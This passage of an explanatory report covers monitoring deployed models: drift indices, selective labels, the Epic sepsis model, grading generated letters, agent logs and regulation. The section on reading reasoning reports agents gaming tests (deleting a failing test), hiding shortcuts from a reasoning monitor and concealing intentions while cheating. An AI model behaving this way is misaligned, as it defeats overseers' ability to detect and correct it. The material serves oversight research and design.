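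The rule of thumb does not account for the number of applicants. With ten bins and only 90 applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1. A single small bin can also dominate the total, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). For example, a bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% of applicants adds almost 0.1. The paper gives a standard error for the PSI, so an analyst can test whether a change is larger than chance would produce. With very large samples, however, such tests also detect changes too small to matter.

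A high PSI does not show what caused the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record, every applicant gains an enquiry, although nobody has become less able to repay.

A low PSI can be more dangerous, because the index doesn't measure outcomes. Suppose the shares in the table had stayed at 50%, 30% and 20%, but rising rents had doubled the default rate in every bin. The PSI would be zero, but the model would predict only half the actual default rate. Scores may also look stable when applicants have higher incomes but more debt, because the two changes can cancel out. The lender should therefore calculate the index for each feature as well.

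### Outcomes that arrive late or never

When outcomes arrive late, monitoring can track an earlier event instead. Hospitals sometimes use readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes. A lender could count missed first payments, but it would have to check from time to time that they predict the later outcome.

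Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender does not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can measure its model only on the people the model approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports unusual data on how much this matters. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 loan applications in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved normally.

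A model tested only on approved customers can look much better than it is. In one simulation, the expected share of bad loans was 1.4% when measured on past approvals but 21% among new applicants whom the same model would approve.

The same gap exists in other fields. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of courts, which learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that defendant. Similarly, employers learn how well applicants interview only if they interview them. Retraining can entrench a model's mistakes. If a lending model wrongly rejects nearly everyone from one town, the new data will include hardly any borrowers from that town whose repayments could reveal the error.

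The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the model would reject. A lender that rejects 20,000 applicants a year could approve 200 of them. If 130 defaulted, the default rate among rejected applicants would be between 58% and 71%, precise enough to show whether the threshold is roughly right.

This information costs money. At Monedo's rates, 1,967 random approvals would produce about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals. If each bad loan cost the lender €300, the sample would cost about €159,000. Borrowers are harmed too, because someone who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. Keeping the loans small limits the harm to both. In some fields the method is unacceptable, since a court, for example, could hardly release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

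Employers can gather the missing information at less risk, since an interview commits them to little. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies software that screens CVs partly to learn about applicants, instead of choosing only those who resemble past successes. A benefits agency has the reverse problem, because it investigates flagged claims and learns little about the rest. It can investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, though this takes staff time and causes some trouble for honest people. It should keep paying the people in the sample while it investigates.

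Kozodoi and colleagues also tested a cheaper method. Software assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome, based on an existing model's predicted probability of default, then measures the new model on approved and rejected applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The typical error in estimating the new model's *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad loan has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, fell from 0.123 to 0.011. The method relies on the existing model's predictions for applicants whose outcomes nobody observed, and Monedo's random approvals were needed to show that those predictions were good enough.

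### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if treatment prevents the predicted harm. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 cases, so only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorate.

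| | What the records show | What would have happened without the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |

A committee that saw only the records might switch the model off, although it had helped 30 people. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that this bias grows as a model becomes more successful. Their correction adds back the cases that treatment prevented:

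true share of alerts that are right = observed share + (cases prevented / patients flagged)

Here that is 20% + 30/100 = 50%. The hospital has to estimate how many deteriorations were prevented from data on how well the treatment works, and the estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. It could instead withhold the model's warnings for a random tenth of flagged patients and see what happened to them. In the example, that would allow about three deteriorations that doctors would otherwise have prevented, which is hard to justify once the benefit is clear.

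A deployed model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond better to it. These patients now die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate.

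A hospital has to track what happens to patients as well as whether the model's predictions were correct. Even then, the results don't show conclusively whether the model helps, since deaths may fall because of a mild winter, or not fall because doctors ignore the warnings.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

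*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested a commercial sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It found only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

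Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by predicting what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after treatment had begun.

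The model had probably performed this way since its launch at Michigan, so drift was probably not the cause of this failure. The same hospitals also saw a sudden change when the pandemic began. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The extra alerts may have been accurate, since the remaining patients were sicker, but staff still had to deal with them.

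In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied it in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores, so its warnings could not change the outcomes (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did the same at Tufts with an unadapted version (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

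| Hospitals and dates of data | Version | Visits or stays | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2, adapted | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, set by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, adapted | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts, 2024 | 2, not adapted | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

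The second version performed better than the first on every measure in all four health systems, yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. Most flagged patients still do not have sepsis, largely because few of the patients monitored have it.

Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Measured performance also depends on how researchers define sepsis and score predictions. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. At Tufts, it was 0.86 when researchers used each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when they judged every prediction, a stricter measure that counted 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, partly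 because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one.

Dutta and colleagues found no drift, but their measurements covered less than six months. A hospital that adopts the model should first run it silently on its own patients, then repeat the measurement every year and after any large change in who is admitted.

### Sampling and grading generated text

When a benefits office sends 10,000 generated letters a month, no later outcome will show whether each letter was correct, so staff have to read some of them. They can estimate how often the letters contain errors from a random sample, and read more of the letters that matter most. For example, if 1,000 of the letters are refusals, staff might grade 200 of those and 100 of the rest. If 4% of the graded refusals and 1% of the other graded letters contain a serious error, the estimated overall rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%.

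A system may still make errors even if a sample of its letters contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen letters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n. With no errors in 3,000 letters, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or ten bad letters a month if the system sends 10,000.

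At 12 minutes a letter, reading 3,000 would take 600 hours. Many organisations therefore have another language model do the grading. It can read every letter, but it makes mistakes too. It flags a share of the bad letters equal to its *sensitivity*, and clears a share of the good ones equal to its *specificity*. The office can correct for both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

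If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of letters, the true rate of faulty letters is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. More than half of the flagged letters are fine. The same calculation can estimate how common fraud has become from the share of claims a classifier flags, as long as only the base rate has changed.

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be 3.8% if the specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.97, and 1.3% if it were 0.96. A grader reduces human work, but people would still have to check its verdicts on about 1,100 good letters to know the specificity to within one percentage point.

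Model graders also have biases that this formula does not remove. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that graders tend to prefer longer answers and whichever answer comes first. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent, and an office can check by grading each pair in both orders. A grader may also share the letter-writing model's mistakes, such as an outdated appeal deadline, unless the office gives it the current rules.

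A supplier can also replace or update a model without its customers noticing. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The later version was 51% accurate at telling whether a number was prime, down from 84% for the earlier one. A customer can ask for a dated version, though suppliers eventually retire these. The customer can also run the same 200 old cases every night and compare the answers. If the grader changes, the share of flagged letters may jump even though the letters are no worse, so the office should have the old and new graders mark the same batch.

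### Logs of what agents do

Permission checks cover an agent's actions one at a time, before they run, while monitoring can examine the whole sequence afterwards. Suppose a shop caps refunds at €100, and its agent gives one customer nine refunds of €95 over three days. Each refund passes the check, but a program that adds up refunds by customer would flag the €855 total.

A useful log contains the user's request, every tool call and its result, the model's version, and the reason each action was allowed. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because an agent that can delete files might delete it. The log often contains personal data, so the organisation also has to restrict who can read it.

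People cannot read every log. If an agent completes 5,000 tasks a day and staff can examine 50, a second model could choose the 40 most suspicious and software could pick ten at random. The random picks reveal problems that the second model misses. If staff find no problems in a month of random picks, about 300 tasks, the rate of missed problems is probably below 1%.

Bengio and colleagues write that monitoring can also cover a model's internal computations and the hardware it runs on, but warn that all these methods have substantial limitations. An organisation that rents a model usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

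### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it sometimes reveals a plan that the actions alone would not. A coding agent might write that it will make a failing test pass by deleting the test. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of certain cheats, compared with 60% for one with access only to the actions.

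Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make its shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overstated how well the penalty worked.

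Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had deliberately applied such a penalty, and their model learned to hide its intentions while it kept cheating. They too advise against strong training pressure on the reasoning. The sensible policy is to use the reasoning to find problems but keep it out of the training signal. Even then, the absence of a suspicious plan is weak evidence that the agent behaved well, so a monitor should compare the reasoning with the log of actions. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which makes that comparison less reliable.

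### What an alarm must trigger

Monitoring only protects people if someone acts on the results, so the organisation should decide in advance which results trigger an alarm and who must respond. Suppose an office grades 400 letters a week and normally finds serious errors in eight of them (2%). If the alarm goes off at 17 such letters, chance alone will trigger it about once every five or six years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has a little over a 40% chance of going off each week, so the office will usually learn of the problem within a month. With a lower threshold, the office would learn of the problem sooner but have more false alarms.

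The right response to errors depends on their cause. If they began with a new version of the model or its instructions, the office can return to the earlier version, as long as it kept a copy. That will not help if the law or the claimants have changed, because the earlier version is out of date too. Under guidance the Federal Reserve issued in April, US bank regulators also expect a bank to consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that no longer performs as it should.

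When the cause is unknown and the harm is serious, the office should suspend the system. This is realistic only if staff can do the work without it. Michigan's hospitals could pause their sepsis alerts because doctors still examined patients. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't do the same, so offices should rehearse a suspension before they need one.

Stopping the system does not help people it has already harmed. If an office discovers on 20 April that its letters have given the wrong appeal deadline since 3 March, it should write to everyone who received one, extend their deadlines and reopen any appeal it rejected as late. It can find these people only if it stored each letter with its date and the version of the model that wrote it. For a classifier, it would also need to have stored the inputs and the threshold. The office should correct the errors without waiting for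 complaints. In Michigan's unemployment scandal, reviewers reversed about 44,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed.

### What NIST and the AI Act ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Under the framework, organisations should monitor systems in use, collect user feedback, and plan how to handle appeals, respond to incidents and retire systems. They should also give someone the responsibility and the means to switch a system off, and tell affected communities about incidents. The framework sets no error limits or deadlines.

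The EU's AI Act sets binding monitoring rules, mainly for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, the provider must have a written monitoring plan and collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. An organisation that uses the system must also monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

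Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after they or the user become aware of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, these duties will take practical effect in December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

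The deadlines suit sudden accidents better than slow drift. A hiring program that gradually starts to reject more qualified women may be breaking discrimination law, but no single rejection looks like an incident. Since the 15 days start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that never compares its error rates by sex may never have anything to report. Regulators should therefore ask to see a provider's written plan, what it measured, and how large an error had to be for its monitoring to detect it.

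## One benefits claim handled by three kinds of system

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims a year for a benefit that depends on income, savings and health, and 80,000 of the claimants are entitled to it. In Design A, a classifier approves the clear cases. In Design B, a language model reads the documents and drafts a decision with reasons. In Design C, an agent does the same and also writes to claimants, changes records and issues payments.

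The example uses a high and a low estimate of the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, both based on real studies. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values from the wrong cell, so 80% is a reasonable high estimate for simple facts. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's written rules. The low estimate, 14%, comes from Anthropic's trial with paid testers.

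| Assumption | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year, and how many are eligible | 100,000 and 80,000 | invented |
| Design A: refused by a rule, approved by the classifier, referred | 17,000, 77,000 and 6,000 | invented |
| Staff time per claim in Designs A and B | 10 and 25 minutes | invented |
| Design B: proposed refusals, and how many are wrong | 20,000 and 2,000 | invented |
| Design C: actions per claim, and share that are dangerous | 12 and 1 in 10,000 | invented |
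| Errors that a good reviewer catches | 80% | borrowed from Beck and colleagues |
| Errors that a poor reviewer catches | 14% | borrowed from Anthropic's trial |
| Harmless actions blocked, dangerous actions missed | 0.4% and 17% | borrowed from Anthropic's auto mode for coding |

All other figures about the agency, including costs, limits and time allowances, are invented too.

### Design A: a classifier that can only approve

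Real agencies differ in what they let software decide alone. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, uses no machine learning for automated decisions, but its fixed rules can refuse some claims, for example when a social assistance applicant has sent no bank statements. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool, based partly on machine learning, that approves eligibility in routine applications to extend a visit. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends refusal, and officers approve most of the cases it passes to them.

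Design A combines the two:

1. A fixed rule refuses 17,000 claims because the claimant's own figures fail a condition, such as the savings limit.
2. The classifier estimates how likely each remaining claim is to be ineligible, and approves the 77,000 with a probability below 5%.
3. Software refers the other 6,000 to officers without recommending a decision. At 10 minutes each, they take 1,000 hours a year.

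A referral costs €5 in staff time, and the agency values the claimant's extra wait at €45, for a total of €50. Wrongly approving a claim costs €1,000 on average, so a referral is worthwhile when the probability of ineligibility is at least 50 / 1,000, which gives the 5% threshold.

The rule needs its own safeguards, because nobody reads those 17,000 claims. Before refusing a claim, the software shows the claimant the figure that fails the condition and allows 14 days to correct it. If 200 people have mistyped a figure and 160 correct it, the other 40 are wrongly refused. Kela also cancels certain benefits automatically when a customer doesn't answer a request for information. A customer who doesn't answer may be in hospital, which makes these cancellations harder to call indisputable, so Design A refers such cases to an officer.

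To check outcomes, the agency mixes 100 automatically approved claims, unmarked, into the 500 referrals that officers receive each month. Officers decide these claims in full, which takes 200 hours a year, and the agency compares their decisions with the automatic approvals. If 500 of the 77,000 approvals are wrong, the year's sample should contain about eight of them. Someone also checks 50 of the rule's refusals each month against current law.

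Anyone whose claim is refused can have a caseworker assess it. Nav, Norway's benefits agency, gives the same right to people whose applications it processes automatically. An officer who has not seen the claim before decides any appeal. If three appeals succeed on the same ground in one month, every refusal on that ground is checked. Australia's welfare department failed to make this kind of check during Robodebt.

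Officers can still make mistakes. Suppose 500 eligible people among the referrals have something misleading in their file, such as a former employer listed as current. If officers catch 80% of these problems, they wrongly refuse 100 people, which brings Design A's total to 140. An agency that wanted no automatic refusals could send the rule's 17,000 cases to officers too, which would take them about 2,800 more hours.

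### Design B: a language model that drafts the decision

The language model can use a doctor's letter or a claimant's explanation, which a simple classifier handles badly. It proposes 80,000 approvals and 20,000 refusals. To keep its output checkable, the agency restricts most of it:

- The decision must be "approve", "refuse" or "refer". In the example, officers decide the few referred claims from the file, and the totals leave them out.
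- The ground for refusal must be one of 12 conditions in the law.
- Ordinary software calculates the amount and the appeal deadline.
- The explanation is free text, but every factual claim in it must cite a document and page.

Software then compares names, dates, income and savings with the agency's records, and checks that each quoted passage appears in the cited document. It cannot reliably determine whether the passage supports the conclusion or whether the draft omits something important.

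Such errors can be common. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed. If those were a random sample, the true failure rate would be between 17% and 28%. The tool reportedly uses GPT-4o, an old model, so a newer one might do better. Asylum seekers can correct the interview record but never see the summary. Design B instead sends claimants the list of facts behind a proposed refusal, because they are the most likely to notice a missing doctor's letter.

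An officer reviews all 20,000 proposed refusals. At 25 minutes each, this takes about 8,300 hours, or a year's full-time work for about five people. If 2,000 of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, 400 eligible people are refused. That number is optimistic, because many mistakes will involve misapplied rules. If half do, and reviewers catch only 31% of those and 80% of the rest, 890 eligible people are refused.

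The design of the review screen can affect which errors officers catch. When Beck and colleagues required workers to type in the right value after rejecting a suggestion, the workers rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They also replaced fewer correct values with wrong ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. In a benefits office, though, a missed error costs a claimant money, while a needless objection only leads to a second look, so reviewers should be able to send a draft back with one click and leave the rewriting to someone else. Bonuses for accuracy are unlikely to help much, since they made no clear difference in the experiment.

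A mistaken refusal is always a harsh mistake, and people may be especially reluctant to correct those. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. The agency should include harsh mistakes among the errors it plants to test reviewers, and should show reviewers the evidence before the proposed decision.

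Officers read a random sample of 1,000 of the 80,000 proposed approvals, which takes about another 420 hours. If 25 are wrong, the year's total of wrong approvals is probably between 1,400 and 2,900. Officers also have to check the amounts in the sample, because someone whose income the model misread can be approved but underpaid.

The agency should run the model on past claims before it goes live, and be willing to delay the launch if the model isn't accurate enough. Nevada's employment agency had been considering an AI tool for unemployment appeals since the summer of 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it, according to The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). That tool also requires human verification.

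### Design C: an agent that writes, records and pays

The agent in Design C takes 12 actions per claim, or 1.2 million a year. It might read the form, look up three records, request and file a missing document, draft the decision, update two records, prepare a letter, schedule the payment and close the case. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the agent takes 120 dangerous actions a year.

With auto mode's error rates, a permission check would block about 4,800 harmless actions a year and let through about 20 of the 120 dangerous ones. Only about one block in 50 would stop a dangerous action. These figures are only illustrative because the error rates come from coding, and even there the 17% miss rate is uncertain, so the number of misses could be anywhere from 11 to 36. At five minutes each, reviewing the mistaken blocks would take an officer 400 hours a year, so software should first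 return the block to the agent with a reason, as auto mode does.

The check needs rules for this job. Anthropic groups its rules for coding into four kinds, and each has an equivalent in a benefits office:

- Destroying or leaking data could mean sending a medical file to the wrong person.
- Weakening security could mean switching off the payment log.
- Trusting unverified material could mean paying into an account named in an e-mail attachment.
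- Bypassing review could mean posting a refusal before an officer has signed it.

Firm limits on the agent's permissions matter more than the check, because they also apply to the 20 actions it misses.

| Action | Limit | Can the agency undo it? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | this claimant's file only | no, once the agent has passed data on | nobody |
| Update an address | software keeps the old version | yes, but not letters already sent | permission check |
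| Pay an approved benefit | amount from the signed-off calculation, account already on record, at most €1,500 | yes, until the evening payment run | ordinary software |
| Change a bank account | agent can only prepare the request | yes, but money already paid may be gone | officer, after phoning the claimant |
| Refuse, stop or reclaim a benefit | agent can only draft | only partly, because the claimant may miss the rent | reviewing officer |
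| Delete a record | agent has no permission | not applicable | administrator, outside this system |

Software counts an approval as signed off once the decision has passed Design B's checks, so the agent cannot raise an award itself. The agency approves about 320 claims per working day. If the average first payment is €600, it pays out about €192,000 a day and can cap the daily total at €250,000. A fault that staff notice after two payment runs then costs at most €500,000. If all 20 missed actions were payments at the €1,500 limit, they would cost €30,000. Payment limits don't stop the agent from leaking a medical file, so it should also be unable to e-mail documents outside the agency.

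Design C needs all of Design B's human review, plus time for bank account changes. If 4,000 people change accounts each year and each request takes five minutes, that adds about 330 hours a year. The agent saves clerical work but does not reduce the time spent reviewing decisions.

### What sorting the mail can do without

Mail sorting doesn't need most of these safeguards, because a mistake usually wastes only a few minutes. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes software that scans about 25,000 letters and other documents a day and sorts them into nine themes, such as a change of address. The software has no appeal route because it does not affect anyone's benefit.

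Developers tested the sorting software on at least 15 artificial documents per theme, and it made no mistakes. Software with an 18% error rate would pass all 15 tests about one time in 20. This much evidence is tolerable for sorting mail, particularly as staff checked the output daily after launch, but it would be far too little for refusing benefits.

The invented agency could drop individual review, explanations and appeals for its own mail sorter. It should keep a button for sending a misrouted letter to the right queue, and each press would also record an error without extra work. If the sorter misroutes 50 letters a day and each takes two minutes to redirect, staff spend 100 minutes a day redirecting them. Software should also stamp each letter with its date of arrival, so that an appeal isn't treated as late because it was misrouted.

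Urgent letters need more protection. For online messages, the department uses a different tool, which flags those that suggest a risk of harm. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages*, the tool caught 79.7% of urgent messages in 2024, and 15.3% of its flags were correct. Staff read every message, so the roughly one in five urgent messages that the tool misses are read later. The low share of correct flags is acceptable because a false alarm only moves a message up the queue.

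### Safeguards by type of system and by stakes

Canada's directive on automated decisions also sets stricter requirements for systems with greater impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 version required no expert review or staff training at the lowest impact level, but at least two expert reviewers and recurring training at the highest. At every impact level, departments must test and monitor the systems the directive covers and give people any available way to challenge a decision, according to the Secretariat's 2026 guide.

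In the table below, stakes are low when an error wastes minutes, as in mail sorting. They are medium when an error loses money or time the agency can restore, as with most approvals. They are high when someone could lose income they need. Each column includes the safeguards to its left and adds more.

| System | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | test cases, easy correction | comparison with the law, monthly sample | undisputed facts only, chance to correct them first, appeals that trigger wider checks |
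| Classifier | count of corrections | calibrated scores, threshold based on costs, referral, random outcome checks | no automatic refusals, error rates for each group, appeal to a new officer |
| Text generator | fixed labels or templates | facts checked against records, graded random sample | review of every adverse decision, facts sent to the claimant, planted errors |
| Agent | minimal permissions, log, no deletion | payment caps, time to undo, permission check | agent only prepares the action, a person carries it out with separate credentials |

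### If reviewers catch 14% of errors instead of 80%

The next table counts wrongful refusals in all three designs. For Design C, it also counts missed dangerous actions and fraudulent bank account changes that officers approve, assuming 40 fraudulent requests a year. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 140 | 400 | 428 |
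| Reviewers catch 14% of errors | 470 | 1,720 | 1,774 |
| Dangerous actions are ten times as common | 140 | 400 | 612 |
| The savings limit is out of date for a year | 3,140 | 2,470 | 2,498 |

Poor review does the most damage in Designs B and C, because each relies on reviewers to catch 2,000 wrong refusals. The damage is slightly worse in Design C, where officers also approve more fraudulent account changes. Reviewers now catch only 280 errors in the same 8,300 hours, instead of 1,600, so each correction takes about 30 hours instead of five. Design A is affected least because only 500 eligible people depend on an officer noticing something misleading. The test may overstate the damage in Design A, because its officers have no recommendation to accept by default.

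An outdated savings limit reverses the order. Suppose the government raises the limit but nobody updates the software, and 3,000 of the refusals are wrong as a result. Under Design A, no officer sees them. Under the other two designs, reviewers catch 31% if they do as well as the workers in Beck and colleagues' study did on rule errors. But any of the three designs could stop the mistake early if someone acts on the first sign of it. Design A's monthly check of 50 refusals would include about nine wrong ones, and under the other designs, a single reviewer who knew the new limit could report the mistake so that it can be fixed for everyone.

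The agency can reduce its dependence on reviewers by combining the designs. The rule and the classifier would settle the claims they can, and the language model would draft decisions only for the 6,000 referrals. Reviewing these at 25 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, about 5,800 fewer than in Design B. The agency could use some of the time saved to phone each claimant before refusing a referred claim. A call can reveal a missing letter or an outdated employer record that even a careful reviewer may not detect from the file alone.
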